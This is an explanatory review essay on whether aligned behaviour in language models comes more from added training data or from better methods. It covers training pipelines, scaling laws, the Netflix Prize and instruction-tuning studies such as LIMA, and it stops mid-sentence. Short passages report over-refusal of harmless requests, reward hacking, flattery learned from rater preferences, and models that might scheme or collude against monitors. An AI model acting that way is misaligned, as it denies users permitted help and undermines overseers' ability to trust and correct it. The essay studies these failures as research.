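# Does aligned behaviour in language models come from more data or from better methods?

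## What counts as more data and what counts as a better method

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model trained only on raw text will continue a question as readily as answer it. Alignment training aims to get the model to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and answer honestly. To improve it, developers can collect more examples and ratings of good behaviour, or change how the model learns from the ones they have. Machine learning has an old slogan that more data beats better algorithms. Whether this holds for conduct as well as for skill is hard to answer as posed, because "data" and "method" each cover several things, and what counts as data changes from one stage of training to the next.

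### The training pipeline and its units

Few developers publish their training data. Two that do are the Allen Institute for AI and a group of Swiss public institutions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's models, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swiss group's. Their data counts show how widely the units differ.

| Stage | One unit of data | What training raises | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
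|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | a token | probability of the next token | 5.5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Midtraining | a token | the same | 100 billion, in each of two merged runs | 4 trillion, under the name "continued pretraining" |
| Supervised fine-tuning | a prompt with an example answer | probability of that answer | 2.25 million | 3.7 million (text only) |
| Preference optimisation | a comparison between two answers | probability of the better answer relative to the worse | 200,000 | 243,000 |
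| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | a prompt with a checker | expected reward | 105,000 | 349,000 |

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. It trains the model on a very large corpus to give each next token a higher probability, given the tokens before it. Midtraining keeps that objective but shifts the documents towards mathematics, code and text in question-and-answer form. *OctoThinker* (2025) mentions a report that the term "midtraining" first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining but longer than the training that follows, that mixes specialised text with general text.

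In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers. The objective is still likelihood, but of the response given the prompt (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The amount of data can depend on whether one counts conversations or tokens. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same 3.48 million conversations, but included worked reasoning before the answers for only one copy. Over the full runs, that copy saw 10.2 billion tokens, more than twice the other's 4.4 billion. A count of examples can also include repeated prompts. About 753,000 of Olmo's examples are mathematics items from a collection that repeats each prompt 16 times with different answers.

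In preference optimisation, a human or machine judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers can train a reward model to predict these judgements, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score of the language model's answers. They can also train the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both projects used DPO. The comparisons for the smaller Apertus model were created after training began. The model wrote twelve new answers to each prompt, a second model scored them, and the best and worst became the pair. This produced 243,000 comparisons from roughly 2.9 million scored answers.

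In the last row of the table, a program replaces the judge, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or by running code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring this where the task allows it: there is no trained reward model whose noise could dominate the learning signal. A single stage can mix both kinds of scoring, and about a fifth of Olmo's prompts at this stage are chat prompts that a language model scores. The order of the stages also varies. Olmo's preference stage comes before its reinforcement learning, while Apertus's comes after.

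Reinforcement learning also makes the number of prompts a poor measure of the amount of data, because a model can train on many attempts at the same prompt. Ettinger and colleagues extended one run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same set of prompts, so the model made about three times as many attempts at them. Its score on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

### Four causes

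"More data or better methods" runs together four things that a developer can change separately.

**Volume** is the number of units used at a given stage, with everything else held fixed. For example, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, shuffled a training set, cut it into random portions, each about twice the size of the last, and scored every resulting model on one validation set that shared no items with the portions. They needed to shuffle because if a larger portion also contained different kinds of example, the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of volume.

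**Curation** is the choice, filtering, rewriting and mixing of examples. Liu and colleagues isolated its effect at midtraining by giving every model the same number of tokens and varying only their content. In their one-billion-parameter model, a mix with 20% code cut the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A mix with 5% instruction data left the loss at 2.174. Xu and colleagues studied a late stage that trains the model to follow a published charter of principles. Their results depended on which of four sources the prompts came from, but using more than 8,354 prompts from the best source brought no measurable gain.

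The **training objective** is the quantity that training is designed to raise or lower. Ettinger and colleagues found that training their model further to imitate answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. They then paired these answers with poorer ones from a much smaller model and trained their model to prefer the better answer in each pair. At 32 billion parameters, its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 66.2 to 70.7, though its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 83.9 to 80.6. The poorer answers are new data, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the objective. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer, with two runs on the same 5,000 mathematics prompts in the same order, one using rewards from a checker and the other from a reward model.

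That last pair of runs also changes the fourth cause, **oversight**, which means the people, models, checkers and tests that judge behaviour during and after training. Xu and colleagues changed only oversight in their charter stage. The model received feedback on its answers either from an outside model or from itself. Self-criticism produced better agreement with the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but it lowered mathematics performance by roughly 3%, so they kept the outside judge.

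The line between data and method is harder to draw than these definitions suggest. Apertus started with a public set of safety prompts and answers. Some of the answers refused harmless requests, and a few complied with dangerous ones. Xu and colleagues kept the prompts, had another model write new answers, and had a third model check them. This could count as better data, because the training code didn't change and its input was still a list of prompts and answers. But any improvement would come from the choice of models to write and check the answers and from the standard for a good refusal, so it could also count as a better method.

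We call this curation. Curation also includes a judge whose verdict only decides which examples stay in the set. A judge belongs to oversight when its verdict is used as the training signal, whether as a comparison, a reward or written feedback, or as the score on a test. Extra passes over the same prompts count as more computation, not more data, even if the model writes new attempts each time. When a change alters two causes at once, we credit them jointly. For example, Xu and colleagues compared fixed DPO pairs with pairs made from the model's own answers. The fixed pairs left the IFEval score at about 80, and the fresh ones raised it to 86.1. Both sets used the same prompts, but the writer of the answers and the judge had both changed.

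### Three behaviours and how to measure them

Instruction-following means doing what the prompt asks, including meeting any requirements about form. IFEval and IFBench use prompts with constraints that a short program can check, such as a length limit, and the score is the share of constraints satisfied. Many real instructions can't be checked this way, so a language model has to grade the responses. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants any discussion of table tennis to focus on one player's forehand serve.

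Measuring refusal takes two numbers, the share of harmful requests that a model declines and the share of harmless requests that it declines (over-refusal). *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) uses a typical pair of tests: SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 unsafe prompts, and XSTest, with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. The results can depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts evasive answers as well as open refusals. In *Narration-of-Thought*, a simple classifier gave Anthropic's models low refusal rates on the unsafe prompts because they steered the user towards support services without complying, and the classifier counted that as engagement.

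Either rate alone is easy to improve, since a model that refuses everything never fails on a harmful request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore borrows two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones, and let z turn a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Then

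d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first, d′, measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. The second, c, measures the threshold for refusing, and a lower c means more refusals of both kinds. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.5. If retraining raises those rates to 95% and 20%, d′ is still about 2.5, because the model has become more cautious without getting better at telling the requests apart. Both measures can miss a refusal that flips when the user rewords the same question, because, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out, over-refusal tests mostly score each prompt on its own.

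Truthfulness is whether what a model says is true, and tests measure it by comparing answers with known facts. Honesty is whether what a model says matches what it believes, as far as its beliefs can be measured. A model with a false belief can therefore be honest and wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's belief by asking neutral questions repeatedly, then gives the model a reason to say something else and checks whether its statement changes. Sycophancy, which is closely related to both truthfulness and honesty, is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) assembles tests in which it means giving in to a user's stated belief.

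All these measurements are most informative when the test items, and ideally the kind of situation they pose, were absent from training. Otherwise a good score may only show that the model has learned the test.

### The learning curve and its floor

Error usually falls as training examples accumulate, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. A common description is

error(n) = E + A n^(−b),

where n is the number of examples, A sets how much error there is to remove, b sets how fast it goes, and E is the error floor, the part that remains however much data of the same kind one adds. Hestness and colleagues fitted this form, a power law plus a constant, to models of fixed size. Across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition they found small exponents, with b mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Better model designs moved the curve down without making it steeper.

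With the invented values E = 0.10, A = 0.5 and b = 0.3, a thousand examples give an error of about 16%, and a million give about 11%. If a change in curation, objective or oversight lowers E to 0.02, a thousand examples give an error of about 8%, well below the error from a million examples at the original E.

Turning the formula round gives the number of examples needed for a target error t:

n = (A / (t − E))^(1/b).

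Reaching a target of 12% takes about 46,000 examples on the first curve and about 210 on the second. The first curve never reaches 10%, however many examples are added. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, likewise asks how much training data or computation it takes to reach a fixed safety target, and insists that any exponent applies only to a particular combination of risk, method and evaluation.

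The formula is an approximation, and alignment data can depart from it. Its curve is smooth and only falls, so it cannot represent the following two results. Xu and colleagues repeated a small set of instruction data five times late in pretraining. Benchmark scores improved but safety got worse, and they attribute the decline in safety to overfitting on the few refusal examples in the set. Ettinger and colleagues tune the size of the preference set because stopping early gave better models.

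The floor is also hard to observe. Hestness and colleagues reached it on toy problems but not in any of their real applications, so a curve that is still falling gives little indication of where it will stop. They list the causes of the floor as randomness in the task itself (Bayes error, which no predictor can remove) and other factors such as mislabelled examples. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) treats the floor as intrinsic to the dataset. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) finds that noise in the target task does not fully explain the floor, which also depends on the gap between the task a model trained on and the task it faces afterwards.

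That gap is where alignment differs most from translation or speech recognition. A transcript of a recording shows fairly directly what the model should produce, while a rater's preference or a rule that rewards confident answers shows it only indirectly.

The dispute over data and methods is therefore largely about what sets the floor, E. If the floor is already low, or falls as models grow, most of the improvement will come from collecting more examples. If the objective or the judge sets the floor, more examples won't lower it. For example, if raters reliably prefer flattering answers, a million more ratings will teach the model to flatter more precisely. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this second view. They had AI agents search for training methods and applied the search to an early version of one of Anthropic's models, which then approached the released model's alignment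 scores with about 2,400 examples, while published pipelines use a hundred to a thousand times as many. But the scores cover only the ten failures that the search targeted, and the floor may be higher for others.

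## The record of the claim that more data beats better algorithms

The best-known evidence that more data beats better algorithms comes from an experiment at Microsoft Research, which Banko and Brill (2001) describe in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They wanted a better grammar checker, and before working on new algorithms, they tested how the existing ones performed when given far more text.

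### Word choice with a billion words

The task was to fill a blank in a sentence by choosing from a set of words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The original word in well-edited text is nearly always correct, so such text provides training examples that nobody has to label by hand. Earlier studies of this task had trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and drew each smaller training set from the same mix of sources.

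Banko and Brill (2001) compared four learners. Three of them (winnow, the perceptron and naive Bayes) weigh many clues from the words around the missing word. The fourth, a memory-based learner, only looks up which word appeared most often next to the same neighbours. When the learners were tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, their accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training text, and it was still rising at a billion words.

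A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, tested a slightly different set of five learners. The worst learner at about 20 million words of training text beat the best at one million. The ranking also changed, with the memory-based learner among the best at one million words and the worst at a billion. The choice of learner still mattered at a billion words, and anyone who had chosen one based on small tests might have chosen badly. Later retellings tend to leave this out. For example, Amatriain (2015), in *In Machine Learning, What is Better*, reads the graph as showing that very different algorithms perform virtually the same.

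Banko and Brill then sampled the mistakes that winnow still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that had never appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In 42%, the clues available to the learner could not determine the right word, as in "It's like you're king of the hill". More data of the same kind would not fix these errors, which would take a learner that uses more of the sentence.

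Most tasks do not come with free labels, so Banko and Brill also tried using the learners to label text. They trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on samples from a million correctly labelled words, ran them on the rest of the corpus, and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. They also tried keeping every machine label.

| Training text | Accuracy, then/than | Accuracy, among/between |
|---|---|---|
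| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| Plus 10 million, unanimous machine labels | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| Plus 100 million, unanimous machine labels | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| Plus 500 million, unanimous machine labels | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 500 million, all machine labels | 76.0% | 53.2% |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

Adding machine-labelled text raised accuracy a little at first and then lowered it. With every machine label included, the among/between classifier did barely better than chance, even though the extra text came from the same corpus that produced 90% accuracy with correct labels. Banko and Brill attribute the decline in the filtered runs to sample bias, since the cases on which ten similar classifiers agree are not typical of the rest. People cite the paper as evidence for the value of more data, but it is also an early demonstration that more data can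 reduce accuracy when a weak classifier supplies the labels.

A year later, Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested the claim on the frequency of single words, a simpler problem. In a billion-word corpus, many of the estimates stabilised as they added text, but some never did. They concluded that large corpora are not enough without attention to the statistical model.

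### Data "in the wild"

In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they judged that its size outweighed these faults. They also described cases where a method works well only once it has enough data. A program that fills holes in photographs by copying from other photographs did poorly with thousands of images and quite well with millions.

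"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced further than other language tasks because their training data already existed, even though both are harder than, for example, sorting documents by topic. People translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, which produces pairs of inputs and outputs. Nobody parses sentences as part of ordinary life, so training data for parsing has to come from skilled annotators, who are slow and expensive and often disagree with each other. This suggests looking for tasks where there is already a record of the behaviour one wants to automate.

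In 2008 the magazine *Wired* helped spread a stronger version when it attributed to Norvig the claim that all models are wrong and that people can increasingly succeed without them. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies having said this and calls it silly. His point was that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn it quickly from data instead of a person deriving it laboriously. His example is a spelling corrector, which can learn from data only because somebody assumed that small slips are more likely than large ones and that word frequencies stay stable over time. On his account, data replaces some of the work of building a model but not the need for assumptions.

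### The Netflix Prize

The slogan's familiar wording comes from a dispute over film recommendations. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions of users' ratings by 10%, and released nearly half a million people's ratings of about 18,000 films. Anand Rajaraman, who taught data mining at Stanford, set his students the problem. He reported in a 2008 blog post, *More Data Usually Beats Better Algorithms*, that one team had built a very sophisticated algorithm, while another had used a very simple one and added film genres from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The second team did much better and came close to the top of the public ranking.

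Yehuda Koren, a member of the leading team, disagreed. In a reply reproduced in *Using IMDb data for Netflix Prize* (2008), he pointed out that the test consisted mostly of films with many ratings and users with few, so the models lacked information about users, whereas genres describe films. He wrote that the IMDb data could help weak models but was redundant for strong ones. Pilászy and Tikk later found in *Recommending new movies* that even ten ratings of a new film predict users' opinions better than its metadata does.

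The students' result is weak evidence that more data beats better algorithms. It compares two class projects, and the second team used the same ratings as the first plus a new kind of information about each film. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether having more examples helps. Rajaraman himself recommended "independent" data and told readers to choose it judiciously.

Better methods can bring diminishing returns, as more data can. Better algorithms won the Netflix Prize in 2009, with a blend of hundreds of models, but Netflix never used the full winning system. FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes a company statement that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work.

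Amatriain, a former research and engineering director at Netflix, explains when each approach helps. A model with too much freedom for its training set fits chance patterns in the data, so it does much better on the training examples than on new ones. More examples help it. A model that is too simple for the problem does badly on both, and more examples change little. Banko and Brill's learners were of the first kind, because they had a separate feature for nearly every word in the vocabulary. Amatriain shows a Netflix production system of the second kind, which stopped improving as its training set grew.

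### Images, and the laws of scale

In the five years to 2017, image-recognition models grew larger and computers more powerful, but the standard training set, ImageNet, stayed at about a million images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained models on 300 million images from Google. An algorithm had assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of them were wrong. Performance still rose with the logarithm of the number of images. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4.

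Two details of the study limit what this result shows. The gain depended on model size, at about 3 points on COCO for a 152-layer network and under 2 for a 50-layer one. Sun and colleagues also used the images with noisy labels only for pretraining, then trained the network on human-labelled images for each task, so the noisy labels never defined what counted as a correct answer on those tasks. In a post about the study, they note that they did not test whether more of this task-specific data would help.

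Google later enlarged the collection to nearly 3 billion images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compares the two versions with everything else unchanged. The model trained on the larger version was already better before the other model had finished its first pass through the smaller one. Neither had yet seen an image twice, so the advantage cannot come only from having more images. The larger version must also have differed in the kind of images it held, so part of the gain came from curation.

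For language models, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind fitted a formula that extends the learning curve of the previous section to two quantities:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of training tokens. If N stays fixed, extra tokens can only bring the loss down to E + A/N^α, so the size of the model sets part of the floor. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade one against the other.

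Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation for larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens with the same amount of computation. This clearly supports using more data, and it also supports better methods, since the improvement came from a corrected rule for dividing computation between model size and data.

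Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) is often cited alongside the claim that more data beats better algorithms, but its subject is computation. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computation, especially search and learning, had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess and Go, a program can generate its own games, so nobody needs to collect data. Computation could achieve so much in those games partly because the rules determine without error who has won.

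The scaling laws also describe loss, which is only loosely related to behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Loss has recently begun to improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on held-out text from its own code. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. We cannot tell from such a curve whether data, methods or computation caused the change.

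### When millions of answers are worth hundreds

All the learning curves so far assume that new examples resemble the old ones and that both resemble the cases of interest. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out in 2018, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, what happens to a survey when this fails. The error of a sample average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that the sample covers, σ is how much people's answers vary, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. But if people with one opinion are slightly more likely to respond, ρ stays away from zero no matter how many people respond.

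Setting this error equal to that of a random sample gives the number of random answers that the large sample is worth:

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) ρ²).

Meng's example is a set of polls that reaches 1% of the American electorate, or 2.3 million people, with a correlation of only 0.005. The effective sample size, n_eff, is (0.01/0.99)/0.000025, or about 400. On a question that divides the population evenly, the estimate would be off by about 2.5 percentage points, while the textbook margin of error for 2.3 million random answers is about 0.06 points, so the sample's size makes a wrong answer seem precise. Ten times as many responses with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 4,400 random ones.

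Labelling mistakes tend to average out if they are unrelated to what is being estimated, which is one reason the image models could tolerate so many. Meng's formula accounts for who answers but not for errors in the answers, so it covers only one of the ways in which people's ratings of model answers can mislead.

### How much progress came from algorithms

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published language models that algorithmic advances between 2012 and 2023 cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. The estimate counts all improvement that growth in computation does not explain, including gains from better training text. For this reason, Beren objects to calling this progress algorithmic in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

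Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the figure by measuring individual improvements. They removed known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most removals increased the computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older design, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold.

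The rest of their reconstruction comes almost entirely from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The first is the move from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lower the learning curve without making it steeper, but this change appears to be an exception. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The extrapolated figure at 2023 compute budgets is 352. The second change is the correction from Kaplan's budget rule to Hoffmann's, which contributes a factor of 3.7. Their total is a factor of about 3,360, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

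They extrapolate a long way from their largest models, which had 29 million parameters, and they warn that the result is sensitive to the slope they measured for the LSTM. They ran no experiments on training data, and they list data selection as one possible reason their total is lower than the earlier one by a factor of 6.5.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han crossed model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by 3.7. This does not necessarily contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change in the longer history. Patel and Han also worked at a small scale, about 10^19 operations, where improvements that grow with scale would look small. They call it naive to conclude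 that the modelling work of those years mattered much less than the data work.

Their result also gives little support to the claim that more data is better. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens. The oldest collection in the comparison, web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, already held about 9 billion, so a model of that size would not run out of text. Its gain from the newer collections therefore has to come mainly from which text they contain. The makers of the newer collections filter much more carefully, in some cases with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data quality.

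All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of loss and finds a rate of progress well above earlier central estimates. That result depends heavily on one family of models, Llama 3.1. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that all have costs halving every six to eight months, but argues that they measure different costs, two for training a model and one for running it.

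### The conditions under which volume won

In each success, the data recorded exactly what the system had to produce, whether that was the missing word, the translation or the next token. When the data recorded only something related, such as film genres for a system that had to predict ratings, a small amount of data on the output itself was more useful.

The labels were also free or nearly free. Banko and Brill estimated that having people check part-of-speech tags on a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. They thought perfect tools for finding the errors in advance might reduce the cost to $2 million. They tried to avoid the cost by using machine labels, which produced the declines in the table above.

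Finally, the test cases resembled the training cases. The match was not exact, because Banko and Brill kept the *Wall Street Journal* out of their training text, but the training and test texts were both edited English and followed the same rules for "then" and "than". When the sample differs from the population in a way that affects the answer, as in Meng's polls, most of the benefit of a larger sample disappears. Amatriain's point about simple models adds the condition that the learner must be flexible enough to use the data it is given.

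Aligned behaviours meet these conditions to different degrees. The web is full of people answering questions and carrying out requests, so instruction-following has the kind of natural record that Halevy and colleagues had in mind, though a messy one. There were hardly any examples of AI systems refusing requests before chatbots existed, and human refusals follow different rules. Honesty is the hardest case because text preserves what people said but seldom what they believed, so a corpus can contain many lies without marking them as lies.

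### Carrying the argument over to alignment

People who apply the lesson to alignment mostly follow Sutton and ask for methods that improve with more computation. *The Sweet Lesson* proposes this as a test for safety research. Its examples include deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written rules before it answers, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a longer argument should give more confidence in the outcome. It also requires the ideal limit of the procedure to be safe, so a method that improves steadily towards the wrong target would fail.

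This condition is important. A commenter on the essay points out that reinforcement learning from a reward model also improves with computation at first, but the true quality of the answers eventually falls while the predicted reward keeps rising. *The Sweet Lesson* proposes that theorists work out where each procedure would end up with unlimited resources, and that experimenters check whether real systems meet the theorists' assumptions. It offers no measurements and does not claim that more examples of good behaviour would be enough.

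The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a similar position in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He writes that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written specifications. He thinks the improvement is too slow given the rising stakes, and lists dishonesty, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer intended) and resistance to deliberate attack as unsolved. He thinks the field needs ways to use computation to make models honest and follow intent, and many rounds of experiments to find them, rather than one clever idea.

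The graphs show Barak's impressions, not data, as the title indicates. His optimism also depends on models' ability to monitor other models. He believes that people can no longer supervise models reliably at scale, and that alignment has kept improving because of this monitoring. It works, he says, because models do not yet show much scheming or collusion. If that changed, developers would struggle even to measure alignment, and could no longer rely on extra computation to improve it.

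## Instruction-following: what a thousand examples teach and what takes more

Tuning has to make a pretrained model answer questions instead of continuing them. Researchers disagree about how much else tuning teaches, and the answer largely determines whether more examples help.

### From many tasks to new ones

Fine-tuning used to produce a separate model for each task. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a single 137-billion-parameter model on 62 datasets, with each task described in plain words. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and removed a whole cluster from training before testing on it. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in the prompt.

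Performance on unfamiliar tasks rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of clusters of training tasks from one to seven, and it showed no sign of levelling off. Each new cluster also added examples, so the result does not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of volume. When they trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, the model did much worse on new tasks. Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

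FLAN's tasks came from academic datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's *InstructGPT* models, versions of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback on a broad range of written instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability to follow instructions and only needed a cue to use it.

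### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how few examples are enough to teach a model to follow instructions. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers in a consistent style.

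Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca project.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use when responding to people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough, and adding more of the same kind should change little.

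Their smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. They tuned 7-billion-parameter models and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The grade stayed flat as they increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold. With the number fixed at 2,000, filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something, though the two sites differ in other ways.

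LIMA's original training set had no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the model failed on 1 of 46. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so pretraining had probably supplied most of the ability.

### What levels off and what keeps improving

All of these results rest on people or models saying which answer they liked. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with objective scores instead. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples and fitted the scores with

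P = a D^(1/b),

where P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. A larger b means that extra examples help less. The table gives their values for Llama 3 8B, and the last column follows from b.

| Training examples | Skill tested | a | b | Score multiplied by, for ten times the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 19.5 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
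| SubQA | questions needing several steps | 11.5 | 7.8 | 1.34 |
| StarCoder Self-Align | programming | 27.1 | 23.4 | 1.10 |
| Conifer | instruction-following (IFEval) | 31.1 | 11.9 | 1.21 |
| Dolly | instruction-following (IFEval) | 30.9 | 21.1 | 1.12 |

More examples helped on every task, but the two instruction sets, Conifer and Dolly, differed greatly. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit requirements, like IFEval's, while Dolly's are ordinary requests, such as how to start running. On the fitted curves, 1,000 Conifer examples give a score of about 55% and 15,000 Dolly examples give about 49%, so the choice of examples mattered more than a fifteenfold difference in their number. The formula for the curves has no upper limit, although a score cannot pass 100%, so it cannot show where the improvement would stop.

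Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers on mathematics and multi-step questions by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

They also tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems and the mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84% of the time and the other model's less than 1%. On the multi-step questions, however, it favoured the more accurate model. This makes LIMA's plateau hard to interpret, because answers can become more accurate without this kind of judge rating them higher.

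The results are weaker evidence against the claim that pretraining supplies the abilities. A model that solves more problems after 7,500 examples may have learned new mathematics or become more reliable at using what it already knew. *VerIF* (2025) shows how large the second effect could be for instruction-following. It tested two models trained by imitation, which could often produce a correct answer but did not do so reliably. When they had 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the share of prompts they got right at least once was over 20% higher than with a single attempt.

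### Making an ability cheaper to reach

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using different meanings of "superficial". They propose measuring how much information has to be added to a model before it performs a task well:

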